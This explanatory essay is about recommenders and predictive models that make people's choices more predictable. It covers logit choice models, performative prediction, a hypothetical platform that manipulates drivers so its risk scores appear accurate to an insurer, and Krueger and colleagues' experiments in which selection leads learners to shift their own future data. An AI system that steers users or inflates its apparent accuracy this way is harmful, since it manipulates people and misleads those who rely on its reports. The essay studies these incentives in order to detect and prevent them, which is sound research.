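# How preference learners and recommenders can create the consistency they measure

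## What a preference learner observes and what counts as consistent choice

A preference learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other feedback. A recommender is a preference learner that also selects the items a person can choose from. Recommenders order the videos on a streaming service's home page, the posts in a social feed and the products in an online shop. Developers of chat assistants also use preference learning when they train a model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

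Suppose a video service measures how often its software correctly predicts which of two videos on the home page a viewer will click. The software is right 65% of the time in January and 80% of the time in December. The obvious explanation is that the software has learned more about viewers' tastes, but the score would also rise if a year of watching what the software showed them had made viewers' clicks easier to predict. Some critics accuse platforms of changing viewers in this way.

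### From choices to preferences

The software has only behaviour to work with, which is ambiguous. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) imagines someone who scrolls past one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. Maybe they like videos of that kind and want more. Maybe the video caught their eye but they think it a waste of time, or they hate-watched it, or their spouse started talking to them and they never looked at it. Brown lists six such readings, all consistent with a log entry of "twelve seconds".

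To infer preferences from clicks, a learner needs a choice model, an assumed link between a person's preferences and the probability of each choice. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call such an assumption almost a necessity. Without it, the learner has to work out from the same clicks what a person wants, how those wants change, and how they lead to clicks. Algorithms exist for solving such problems jointly, but the standard one requires the hidden state to change linearly and have a known number of dimensions. Carroll and colleagues expect neither condition to hold for real people.

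The usual choice model is the logit. It gives each item a number for how much the person values it. For two items, the probability that the person picks the better-liked one is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·d))

where d is the difference in value between the two items and b describes how regular the person's choices are. At b = 0 the person flips a coin, however large the difference. As b grows without limit the person always takes the better-liked item. In between, with d = 1, a b of 1 gives 73 picks in 100 and a b of 4 gives 98.

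With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is exp(b × its value) divided by the sum of that quantity over all the options. Statisticians call this general version the multinomial logit and the version for pairs the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. AI researchers tend to speak of Boltzmann rationality and call b the rationality parameter. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula can cover much more than explicit comparisons. A person who demonstrates a task to a robot, pushes the robot aside or switches it off is choosing that action from a set of things they could have done. The model remains standard for learning from human feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

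To learn from choices, the learner uses the formula in reverse, estimating b·d from how often the person picks each option. If a viewer picks cooking videos over chess videos 73 times in 100, the natural logarithm of the odds (73 to 27) is about 1, so b·d is about 1. Jeon and colleagues describe a Bayesian version, in which the learner starts with a range of guesses about what the person values and shifts weight towards those that make the observed choices likely.

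This calculation gives only the product b·d. A viewer with a mild preference and very regular habits (d = 1, b = 4) produces the same 98 picks in 100 as a viewer with a strong preference and irregular habits (d = 4, b = 1), and no number of further choices between those two items will distinguish them. Developers usually get around this by treating b as a constant. But if a viewer of the video service becomes more regular over the year but has the same preferences, a learner with a constant b will record the change as a stronger preference.

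The formula also limits how accurately software can predict choices. Even software with exactly the right values could do no better than to predict that the viewer will choose the item they like more, and when b·d = 1 that prediction is right 73 times in 100. Accuracy can rise above that if the viewer chooses more consistently, or if the home page pairs videos that the viewer values very differently. The recommender can therefore affect accuracy, because it also decides which pairs appear.

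The logit may not describe people well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to alternative models of noisy choice that are common in marketing research. It also makes the more basic objection that human motivation does not reduce to bare preferences or a utility function.

### Transitivity and stability

Consistency is the degree to which a person's choices fit one stable ordering of the options. The ordering must be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it must stay the same over time. A learner that gives each video a single score assumes transitivity before it observes any choices, because numbers are transitively ordered.

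Pooled choices can form a cycle even when a person has a transitive ranking each time they choose. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who lets his adviser pick where they meet. She teaches in a different building on each of three weekdays and always picks the nearest meeting place, so her ranking is transitive on any given day. Over the three days combined, though, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two times in three.

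Shifting rankings can't excuse everything, though. If a person's choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings, the choice probabilities must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The adviser passes, with a total of 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Suppose a second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time. This adviser fails, with a total of 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to many existing sets of human and animal choices, they found violations about as often as chance alone would produce them, even where the experimenters designed the options to provoke cycles.

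Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to reach the opposite conclusion. People decide slowly when two options are close in value, which is also when noise can flip the answer, so a cycle that comes from noise ought to contain at least one slow choice. In two datasets of repeated choices between lotteries, participants' majority choices formed cycles in 20.56% and 15.42% of the possible cases. Over half of those cycles in one dataset and about 90% in the other consisted entirely of fast choices. Using a stricter version of the analysis, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the cycles reflect truly intransitive preferences, which no mixture of transitive rankings plus noise can account for. This is good evidence that such preferences exist, but it comes from laboratory gambles, and how often people have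 cyclic preferences among videos is unknown.

A viewer's choices can contradict a learner's logit model even when they don't form a cycle. Suppose the viewer picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time. The logit adds the differences in value, so it predicts that the viewer will pick X over Z about 90% of the time. Even a much looser condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires at least 80%. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* reports that Rieskamp and colleagues found little evidence that majority choices form cycles, but plenty of evidence against strong stochastic transitivity. Real choices therefore violate the logit more often than they violate transitivity itself.

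Failures of stability are more visible. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (2024), Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn gave people the same pairs of gambles four times in one session. Across all the repetitions, people made the same choice 80.7% of the time, so roughly one comparison in five showed a reversal. Choices also depend on context. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), an experiment on how people compare ways of dividing a budget, 69 of 76 participants chose transitively within every group of options, but only 26 kept the same ordering when the experimenters transformed the options by a different amount.

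Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, point out that someone who likes two options equally has no reason to pick the same one twice, so a reversal isn't always a failure. Indifference is the case d = 0 in the logit. Dohmen and Gerasimou showed 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times. When the analysis allowed for ties, about a quarter of participants behaved like consistent maximizers throughout.

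The same experiment has a result that matters for any claim about what a recommender does to people. Participants got no feedback and no new information between rounds. Even so, the share whose choices fitted a strict ordering nearly doubled from the first round to the last, when it reached 57.5%. Spicer and colleagues also saw consistency rise with repetition, but the choices came no closer to the gambles' expected value. People leaned more on simple rules of thumb instead. Merely asking people the same thing again can make them more consistent, then, with no recommender involved, and the added consistency need not mean better choices. (Whether people in such experiments uncover an ordering they already had or build one as they go is a long-running dispute in psychology.)

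### Slates, rewards and horizons

Unlike the learner described so far, which only observes choices, a recommender also selects what to show. A slate is the list of items on the screen at one time, such as the row of videos on a home page. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick its next action, here the next slate, based on the slates and choices so far. The reward is the number that the system is trained to increase, such as clicks, minutes watched or visits.

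Large platforms typically combine several signals. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring rule from work by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. It adds the predicted probability of a like, three times that of a comment and ten times that of a share, then subtracts points for probable clickbait and low-quality news. Software scores a few hundred candidate posts this way and places the highest-scoring ones near the top, after some reshuffling for variety.

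A myopic system learns to maximize only the immediate reward, ignoring the later effects of its actions. Designers can instead train a system over a longer horizon, meaning that it learns to maximize reward over more future steps. They usually do this with reinforcement learning. The system tries out slates of recommendations, records the immediate and later rewards, and adjusts its policy to show slates that lead to more reward more often.

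Suppose a service can offer a viewer either a comedy clip or the first episode of a serial. The clip has a 60% chance of a click tonight and leaves tomorrow's chance at 60%. The serial has a 50% chance tonight, but offering it raises tomorrow's chance to 80%. A myopic policy picks the clip. A policy with a two-evening horizon picks the serial, because it brings 1.3 expected clicks rather than 1.2. The calculation is the same whether the viewer found a show they would always have loved or the first episode gave them a taste they didn't have before.

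Ie, Jain and colleagues wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) that most practical recommenders estimated immediate engagement and ignored long-term effects on users. They developed a way to apply reinforcement learning to whole slates of recommendations and tested it in live experiments on YouTube. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs on its home feed, search results and notifications. The system's ideal objective is a sum over future steps, where each step earns 1 if the user comes back or stays active within a set window and 0 otherwise. A discount factor reduces the weight of later steps. At 0.9 per step, a return ten steps away counts for about 0.35.

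Pinterest does not optimize that sum directly. Returns are sparse and delayed, and it is hard to tell which recommendation led to them. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of interaction data and is harder to use with an enormous number of possible items. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour within a session that correlated with later returns, such as saving an image or following a long chain of related ones, and rewarded their ranking models for producing it. Engagement and retention both rose in live tests. The approach also works with ordinary supervised models, so a recommender that doesn't use reinforcement learning may still be designed to optimize for more than the next click.

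### Predictable, consistent and easy to satisfy

A person's choices are predictable if a given model can forecast them, and consistent if they fit one stable ordering. The person is easy to satisfy if the available items readily earn the system its reward. People tend to confuse these three properties, and many arguments about recommenders go wrong as a result.

Suppose a viewer watches comedy on Mondays, news on Wednesdays and documentaries on Fridays. Software that starts taking the day of the week into account will predict these choices much more accurately, but the choices fit a single ordering no better than before, and the viewer enjoys the evenings just as much. Even real cycles can be predictable. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor fitted a model of how people compare lotteries feature by feature to data from six replications of a classic experiment.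 The model fitted most participants very well, including many whose majority choices formed cycles.

A person's choices can also become more consistent without becoming more predictable, because predictability depends on the model as well as the person. Over some months, a viewer might develop a firm ranking of films based on their cinematographers. If the service's data don't include cinematographers, and the same two films rarely appear together twice, its forecasts of the viewer's choices will stay poor.

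How easy a viewer is to satisfy depends largely on the catalogue. Carroll and colleagues observe that some preferences offer more potential for engagement than others, either because more content exists for them or because a strong taste for one kind of content produces more engagement than a weak one. A devotee of a genre with four films in it is predictable and consistent, but soon runs out of things to watch. If the service buys four hundred more, the devotee becomes easy to satisfy without having changed. A viewer who comes to enjoy nearly everything will click on something in almost any slate, but which video they click is nearly random because they value them all about equally.

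In practice the three often change together. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users with certain tastes choose less randomly than others, and a recommender can get more engagement from those users because they are more likely to pick an item they like.

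## Predicting people better by changing what they do

Predictions about people, unlike weather forecasts, can change what they predict. If a video service predicts that a viewer will like a video and puts it at the top of the page, the viewer becomes more likely to watch it. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives both examples and traces the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true, provided that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The influence can even be useful to a business that wants an accurate record, because it can improve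 that record by changing what people do, whereas weather forecasters can improve theirs only by forecasting better.

### Learning and steering

Statisticians score a predictive model by its risk, which is its average error on some body of data. They usually treat the data as given. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in the original *Performative Prediction*, let the data depend on the model instead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this framework to split a model's risk into two parts:

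PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here φ is the current model and θ is its replacement. D(φ) is the data people produce while φ is in use, and D(θ) is the data they will produce once θ is in use. The performative risk, PR(θ), is θ's average error on D(θ).

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the error the new model would make if nobody changed their behaviour in response to it. Reducing this error is ordinary learning. The part in square brackets is the change in error that comes from people behaving differently under the new model. If it is negative, people have become easier for the model to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

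They acknowledge that the equation is a tautology, since it adds and subtracts the same quantity. But the equation shows what a service would have to measure. The error rate after launch gives only the total. To find the learning part, the service also has to test the new model on the choices of people who are still using the old one.

Even then, D(φ) may not reflect what people wanted before any system influenced them. If the old model shaped viewers' habits for a year, its successor gets credit for "learning" those habits. The basic framework also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, however long it has been running, which is unrealistic for a recommender whose effects build up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses versions that drop this assumption.

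When forecasts affect behaviour, the model with the lowest error may be one that exaggerates. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics applies to a viewer who, left alone, would click on 70% of comedies and 30% of news clips. Suppose the click rate rises by 2 points for every 10 points a forecast is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points it is below. A model that forecasts 70% for comedies will then see a click rate of 74%, while one that forecasts 75% will be exactly right. The second model is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. A forecast of 83% exaggerates, because it produces a click rate of only 77%.

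The model that forecasts 83% is the least accurate about the click rate, but it has the lowest average squared error on individual clicks: 0.183, against 0.188 for the model whose forecast comes true and 0.194 for the one that forecasts 70%. Its exaggerated forecast makes the viewer's clicks more one-sided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the inaccurate rate adds to it.

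Performative power limits how far a firm can steer its users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define it as the largest average change in users' data that the firm could cause by any action available to it. Under some technical conditions, the model that does best on current data and the model that does best once people have reacted differ in performative risk by at most a constant times the firm's performative power. A firm with no power over its users therefore has to rely on learning. The bound is only an upper limit, so a powerful firm may still gain little from steering. In a simple economic model, power is greatest for a monopoly, increases when the firm can personalize its predictions, and falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes.

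### The same scores from different histories

Suppose a viewer values three videos, A, B and C, at 2, 1 and 0, and chooses according to the logit formula with b = 1. The viewer picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. If the service offers each pair once, the three choices can form a cycle in two ways:

- A over B, B over C and C over A, with probability 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.064
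- B over A, C over B and A over C, with probability 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881 = 0.064

Together, these make the chance of a cycle 12.7%. If b rises to 4 while the values stay the same, the viewer picks the better of two adjacent videos 98% of the time, and the chance of a cycle falls to about 0.07%, or roughly one in 1,500.

If a system always predicts the higher-valued video, its error on adjacent pairs falls from 27% to 2% as b rises. If the system caused that rise, the whole improvement is due to steering. The learning part of its risk is still 27%, and the steering part is −25 percentage points. A test of the viewer's consistency would also show a large improvement, but the system has learned nothing about how much the viewer originally valued A, B and C. If it treats b as a constant, its estimates will get worse.

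The system doesn't need to start with the right ranking, either. Suppose it wrongly ranks C first and A last, so that at first it mispredicts 73% of choices between adjacent videos. It then changes the viewer's tastes until C is worth 2, B 1 and A 0, with b at 4. The system is now right 98% of the time, and the viewer almost never chooses in a cycle. The system that started with the right ranking ends with the same scores. An auditor who saw only the final accuracy and consistency figures could not tell whether the viewer's original favourite was A or C.

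### Russell's claim about click-maximizing systems

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argues that this can result from an ordinary business objective, without anyone planning it. Engineers typically design social media recommenders to maximize the probability of a click. Russell says the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show people what they already like, because the system can then supply items that the user will probably click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this respect.

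This is most convincing as a claim about incentives. If some change in users would lead to more clicks, a system that maximizes clicks over time has an incentive to cause it. Whether a particular system learns to do so depends on how engineers train it. Russell says in an endnote that a simple supervised learning algorithm, which learns to predict from past examples, may not have this effect. It might if a company combines it with A/B testing, which means trying different versions on random groups of users and keeping whichever does best. He expects the effect from reinforcement learning and from bandit algorithms (simpler methods that try out options and shift towards those that get better results), as long as they take account of the user's state or history. David Krueger and colleagues later ran experiments to test when training leads a system to act on such an incentive.

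The argument has a gap, because a predictable user does not necessarily click more. Suppose a viewer can either click on a video or close the app, and values the video at 1 more than closing the app. Raising b from 1 to 4 raises the chance of a click from 73% to 98%. If the viewer instead values the video at 1 less than closing the app, the same change cuts the chance from 27% to 2%. The viewer becomes equally predictable in both cases, but clicks rise only if the service offers something the viewer prefers to leaving. Russell partly addresses this when he remarks that it is hard to imagine a category of articles that die-hard centrists would reliably click on.

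A system that minimizes prediction error has different incentives from one that maximizes clicks, but real recommenders can have both. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes modern recommenders as optimizing how accurately they predict clicks, views and engagement, and as producing rankings that shape what people see.

Russell also claims that the consequences include a resurgence of fascism and the dissolution of the social contract that underpins democracies, but the incentive argument can't establish this historical claim. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but asks for evidence that existing ones do. Its author suspects that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain would be tiny compared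 with random noise and the gain from showing people what they already like. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) reports that the evidence on related worries is also mixed.

### Predict, then modify

Russell's system changes people to get clicks, and better predictions are a means to that end. A company might also want accurate predictions because it sells them. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, analyse what happens when such a company can also influence the behaviour it predicts. They present no evidence that any company has done this deliberately. In their main example, which is fictitious, a ride-sharing or social media platform wants to sell an insurer risk scores for individual drivers. The two firms agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the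 app while driving, and the insurer asks for a demonstration.

1. Train. The platform takes a model that it has trained on past data to predict a driver's app use seven days ahead.
2. Predict. It picks a sample of drivers, predicts each one's app use and gives the insurer the predictions straight away.
3. Modify. Over the next seven days it changes the number, type and delivery of the notifications it sends each driver, so as to move their app use towards the prediction. A reinforcement learning system can do this automatically if its objective is to shrink the gap.
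4. Evaluate. On the seventh day the platform records actual app use, compares it with the predictions and shows the insurer how small the errors were.

Since the platform fixes the predictions first, the drivers' behaviour has to change to match them. Drivers with a high predicted risk get more distractions at the wheel and become the dangerous drivers the insurer wanted to avoid. Drivers with a low predicted risk may become safer, so total risk could rise or fall. Shmueli and Tafti point out that a data science team could cause this without malice, by giving the reinforcement learning system a carelessly chosen objective.

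To see where the improvement comes from, start with the standard breakdown of expected squared error for people with a given profile, such as drivers who cover the same distance each day:

error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread in behaviour among people with that profile. Bias is their true average behaviour minus the model's average prediction. Variance is how much the prediction would differ if the model had trained on a different sample. When the platform intervenes, Shmueli and Tafti find that this becomes

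error = new noise + (effect + bias)² + variance

where the effect is the average change in behaviour that the intervention causes among people with that profile. To derive this, they split the gap between actual and predicted behaviour into its random part, the shift that the intervention causes, the model's original bias and the wobble in its predictions. They then square the sum and take averages, and the cross terms drop out.

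Suppose drivers with a certain profile use the app for 10 minutes per hour on average, and the model predicts 14. The bias is −4. With a noise of 9 and a variance of 1, the expected error is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26. If the platform's notifications add 4 minutes, they cancel the bias and the error drops to 10. If they also make the drivers more alike, so that the noise falls from 9 to 1, the error drops to 2. The model still overestimates by 4 minutes how much these drivers would use the app without the notifications, and they now spend 40% more time on their phones while driving. Any increase of less than 8 minutes, not just 4, reduces the error, provided that the noise doesn't grow.

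Shmueli and Tafti also imagine a model that fits a straight line to a curved relationship, so the line is too high for some driving distances and too low for others. The platform can fix this by making some drivers riskier and others safer until their average behaviour falls on the line. Spending money on a better model reduces how much the platform has to change drivers' behaviour.

The formula probably understates what a capable platform could do. It keeps the full variance term, which treats the changed behaviour as unrelated to the model's particular prediction, but the platform steers drivers towards that prediction. If the platform could bring each driver's expected app use exactly to the predicted number, the variance would stop mattering too, and only the new noise would remain.

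The insurer will then use the scores on drivers who weren't in the demonstration. Nobody is adjusting those drivers' notifications to match their scores, so in the example above the error goes back to 26. The scores would stay as accurate as they were in the demonstration only if the platform kept intervening just as effectively on all the drivers it scored. In that case the insurer would be paying for changes in drivers' behaviour, perhaps without knowing it.

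The insurer would struggle to discover this. It would need to know the model's bias, the effect of the notifications, and the noise with and without them to work out the original error from the demonstrated one. Even the platform may be unable to estimate some of these. An ordinary A/B test by the insurer wouldn't help, because random assignment puts manipulated drivers in both groups and their influence cancels out of the comparison. The insurer needs the model's error on drivers the platform did not manipulate.

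A mild form of the same effect occurs on sites that display a predicted rating beside each item. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that people's own ratings shift towards the displayed number. A site that then scores its predictions against those ratings will overestimate how well it predicted its users' tastes.

### Who stays, what they see and what they want

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering" to mean any change in the data that follows from using a model, including but not limited to changes in people's preferences. If a service reports that its viewers' choices have become more consistent, this could have happened in three ways.

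Average consistency may rise because less consistent viewers leave. Imagine 100 viewers who value A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. Half of them choose with b = 1 and half with b = 4. On average they pick the better of two adjacent videos about 86% of the time. If half of the viewers with b = 1 cancel, the average rises to about 90%, although no individual has changed. The service can check for this by following the same people over time, or by looking at how consistent the remaining viewers were at the start.

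The service may also be showing different options. A viewer with b = 1 who chooses among videos worth 8, 4 and 0 behaves exactly like a viewer with b = 4 who chooses among videos worth 2, 1 and 0, because b·d is the same. A recommender that switches to the more widely spaced videos can therefore raise accuracy from 73% to 98% and nearly eliminate cycles without changing anyone's tastes. In slides for a workshop on AI safety, Franklin (2022) argues that recommenders make users more predictable by offering them a narrow selection, often without anyone intending it. To test this, the service could offer viewers some of the original pairs again. If they still pick the better video 73% of the time, the rise in accuracy came from the new options.

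Another possibility is that the same people now want different things. To show this, the service would need to find that the same viewers choose differently from the same pairs. It would also need a comparison group that made similar choices without its recommendations, because repetition alone can make people more consistent. Viewers' choices can also change because they have learned something. As the Effective Altruism Forum post points out, introducing someone to a new YouTube channel may make them more likely to click on its later videos without changing their preferences. They might have liked the channel just as much had they found it years earlier.

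## Auto-induced distributional shift and hidden incentives

Russell's argument left open which training methods lead a system to change its users to improve its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this with small artificial problems in which a learner can improve its score either by doing the task better or by changing the data it will receive later. Their main result is that a learner can behave as intended under ordinary training but start changing its later data to improve its score when engineers add a layer of selection on top, even though the performance measure stays the same.

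### A changed audience and changed interests

A distributional shift is a change over time in the data a model receives. Krueger and colleagues call it auto-induced if the model's own outputs cause it. If a crash-prediction model is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads in winter, the shift is not auto-induced, because the model's predictions did not cause the snow. Real data usually contain both kinds of shift. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory of performative prediction to populations that change both in response to the model and for outside reasons, and works out when repeated retraining can keep up with both kinds of change.

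A recommender can cause two kinds of distributional shift. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), where x is the user, meaning that different people use the recommender. For example, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderates. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), where y is what a given user clicks on, meaning that the same people's interests change. Psychologists have found that people who see a false news story once are more likely to believe it later, and Krueger and colleagues presume that they also become more interested in such stories.

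Suppose half of a site's visitors click on politics 90% of the time and the other half split their clicks evenly between politics and sport. Software that predicts a politics click every time will be right 70% of the time. If enough of the second group leave that they make up only a tenth of the audience, accuracy rises to 86%. It also rises to 86% if everyone stays and the second group starts clicking on politics 82% of the time.

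A company that has changed its audience can draw the wrong conclusions from it about people it has yet to reach. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well an app's developers can generalize from existing users to potential ones when both groups react to the app's predictions. In the worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues also prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

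Auto-induced shift can be harmless or even the whole purpose of a system. When a device warns drivers of an imminent collision, they brake and its prediction turns out false, as its designers intend. In hospital data, by contrast, asthmatics with pneumonia had a lower recorded risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital trusted a model's low risk prediction and treated them less, the resulting shift would harm patients and make the model less accurate. The experiments examine whether a shift benefits the learner, which is therefore a separate question from whether it harms people.

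### When an incentive is present, revealed or pursued

An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way.

Machine learning engineers routinely hide incentives. A model could score better on a test by memorizing the answers, so engineers keep the test data out of training. The incentive still exists, but training doesn't push the model to pursue it. Similarly, a news site's recommender has an incentive to drive away readers who are harder to predict than others. Engineers can hide this incentive by making the system myopic. Even if they reveal it, the system may not drive readers away, perhaps because it is too hard to predict which articles will make people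 leave, or because the system can gain more by changing the interests of those who stay.

This makes incentives hard to study in realistic systems. If a recommender doesn't change its readers, its training may have revealed no incentive to do so, or the recommender may be too small, undertrained or unlucky to have learned to pursue one. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed problems so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. They call these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on code. A learner passes if it doesn't pursue the incentive to shift its own data.

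"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes having no incentive to change people from having an incentive to keep them the same. A system with that second incentive might try to stop its users from changing their minds in response to a good argument. Hiding the incentive to change users avoids this problem.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues wrote that some kinds of training can create a hidden incentive. In the later terminology, the incentive already exists and such training reveals it.

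### A prediction worth getting wrong

In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two numbers, y1 and y2, which both average 0. The variance of y2 is always 1, while the variance of y1 is σ² in a "noisy" state and 0 in a "quiet" one. The score is squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is always 0 for both.

The learner's prediction for y2 determines the next state, which is quiet if the prediction is above 0.5 and noisy otherwise.

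Predicting a value m for y2 gives an expected squared error of 1 + m². A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the current loss and removes σ² from the loss on the next step, which lowers the average loss if σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² = 1, a learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has an average loss of 2 per step, while one that keeps predicting slightly over 0.5 for y2 has an average loss of about 1.25. The second learner has the lower loss even though it has learned nothing more about either number and its prediction for y2 is worse.

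The learner used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which makes small adjustments that reduce the error on the current examples. Those adjustments move the prediction for y2 back towards 0, because the benefit of a quiet state comes one step too late to affect them. Learners trained this way passed the test.

### A game against one's past self

The other unit test is for reinforcement learning, and Krueger and colleagues based it on the prisoner's dilemma. An agent chooses on each step to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on this choice and on its own previous one:

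| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, but cooperating raises the reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. If the agent cooperates with a fixed probability p, its long-run average reward is (p − 1)/2, which increases with p.

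The experimenters wanted a myopic agent, so an agent passes the test by defecting, even though cooperating brings more reward over time. Cooperation represents any action that lowers a system's reward now but improves its situation later, such as showing a viewer a less appealing video that makes them easier to satisfy tomorrow. A designer who chooses a myopic system may be relying on it not to take such actions.

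The basic learning method was REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. When future rewards have zero weight, its average adjustment depends on the difference between the two rewards in the same row of the table. That difference favours defection by 1/2 in both rows, so the agent learns to defect. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, describes how such algorithms generally reinforce the better action in a given situation but not the earlier behaviour that led to a good situation. It leaves open whether this holds for every variant.

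### How selection reveals the incentive

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced for tuning the settings of a learning algorithm while it runs. It trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the software does three things:

1. It scores every learner.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.
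3. It makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is.

Each learner's ordinary training is the inner loop, and selection among learners is the outer loop. Copying a learner transfers everything it has learned as well as its settings, so the outer loop selects directly for behaviour. In both unit tests, the software scored each learner only on the last step of the interval.

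Learners without an outer loop almost never acted on the hidden incentive. With population-based training they often did, especially when populations were large (up to 1,000 learners in the experiments) and the intervals between copying steps were short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates often, and a short interval allows that learner to be copied before ordinary training teaches it to defect.

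Scoring a single step can favour patience because an agent's latest move is correlated with its previous one. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time has probably just cooperated, so it probably starts the scored step in the better row of the table. Its expected score is −0.05, against −0.45 for an agent that cooperates 10% of the time. Both would have done better on that step by defecting, but the software ranks the agents by the scores they actually got, so the habitual cooperator ranks higher.

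Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0, in a version with selection after every step and no inner loop. One agent switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the software replaces one of the others with a copy of it. On the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected on the previous step. The copy earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had cooperated, so the software replaces the original with another copy. If we follow the rule one step further, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the software starts replacing defectors with copies of cooperators. A few steps later, all five cooperate again.

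An outer loop can also reveal the incentive by adding up rewards over a longer period. To isolate this effect, the experimenters replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the interval. Agents then learned to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training produced cooperation even with a one-step interval, so adding up rewards over a longer period can't fully explain its effect.

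Engineers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions that made failure more likely. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* found that larger populations gave better results. A team might therefore enlarge the population just to improve performance, and reveal the incentive without meaning to lengthen the system's horizon.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning, another standard algorithm, sometimes failed the game even without an outer loop. The version in the experiment keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action. It usually picks the action with the higher average, but on one step in ten it picks at random. The experimenters again gave future rewards zero weight.

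If previous moves were evenly split whatever the agent did next, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats itself collects a biased sample. Most of its defections follow defections and earn −1/2, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. Cooperating can then look at least as good on average as defecting.

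In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, and both averages hovered around −0.07. Given the reward table, those averages mean that 93% of cooperative moves, but only 43% of defections, followed a cooperative move. These percentages imply that the agent cooperated about 86% of the time, which is near the middle of the observed range.

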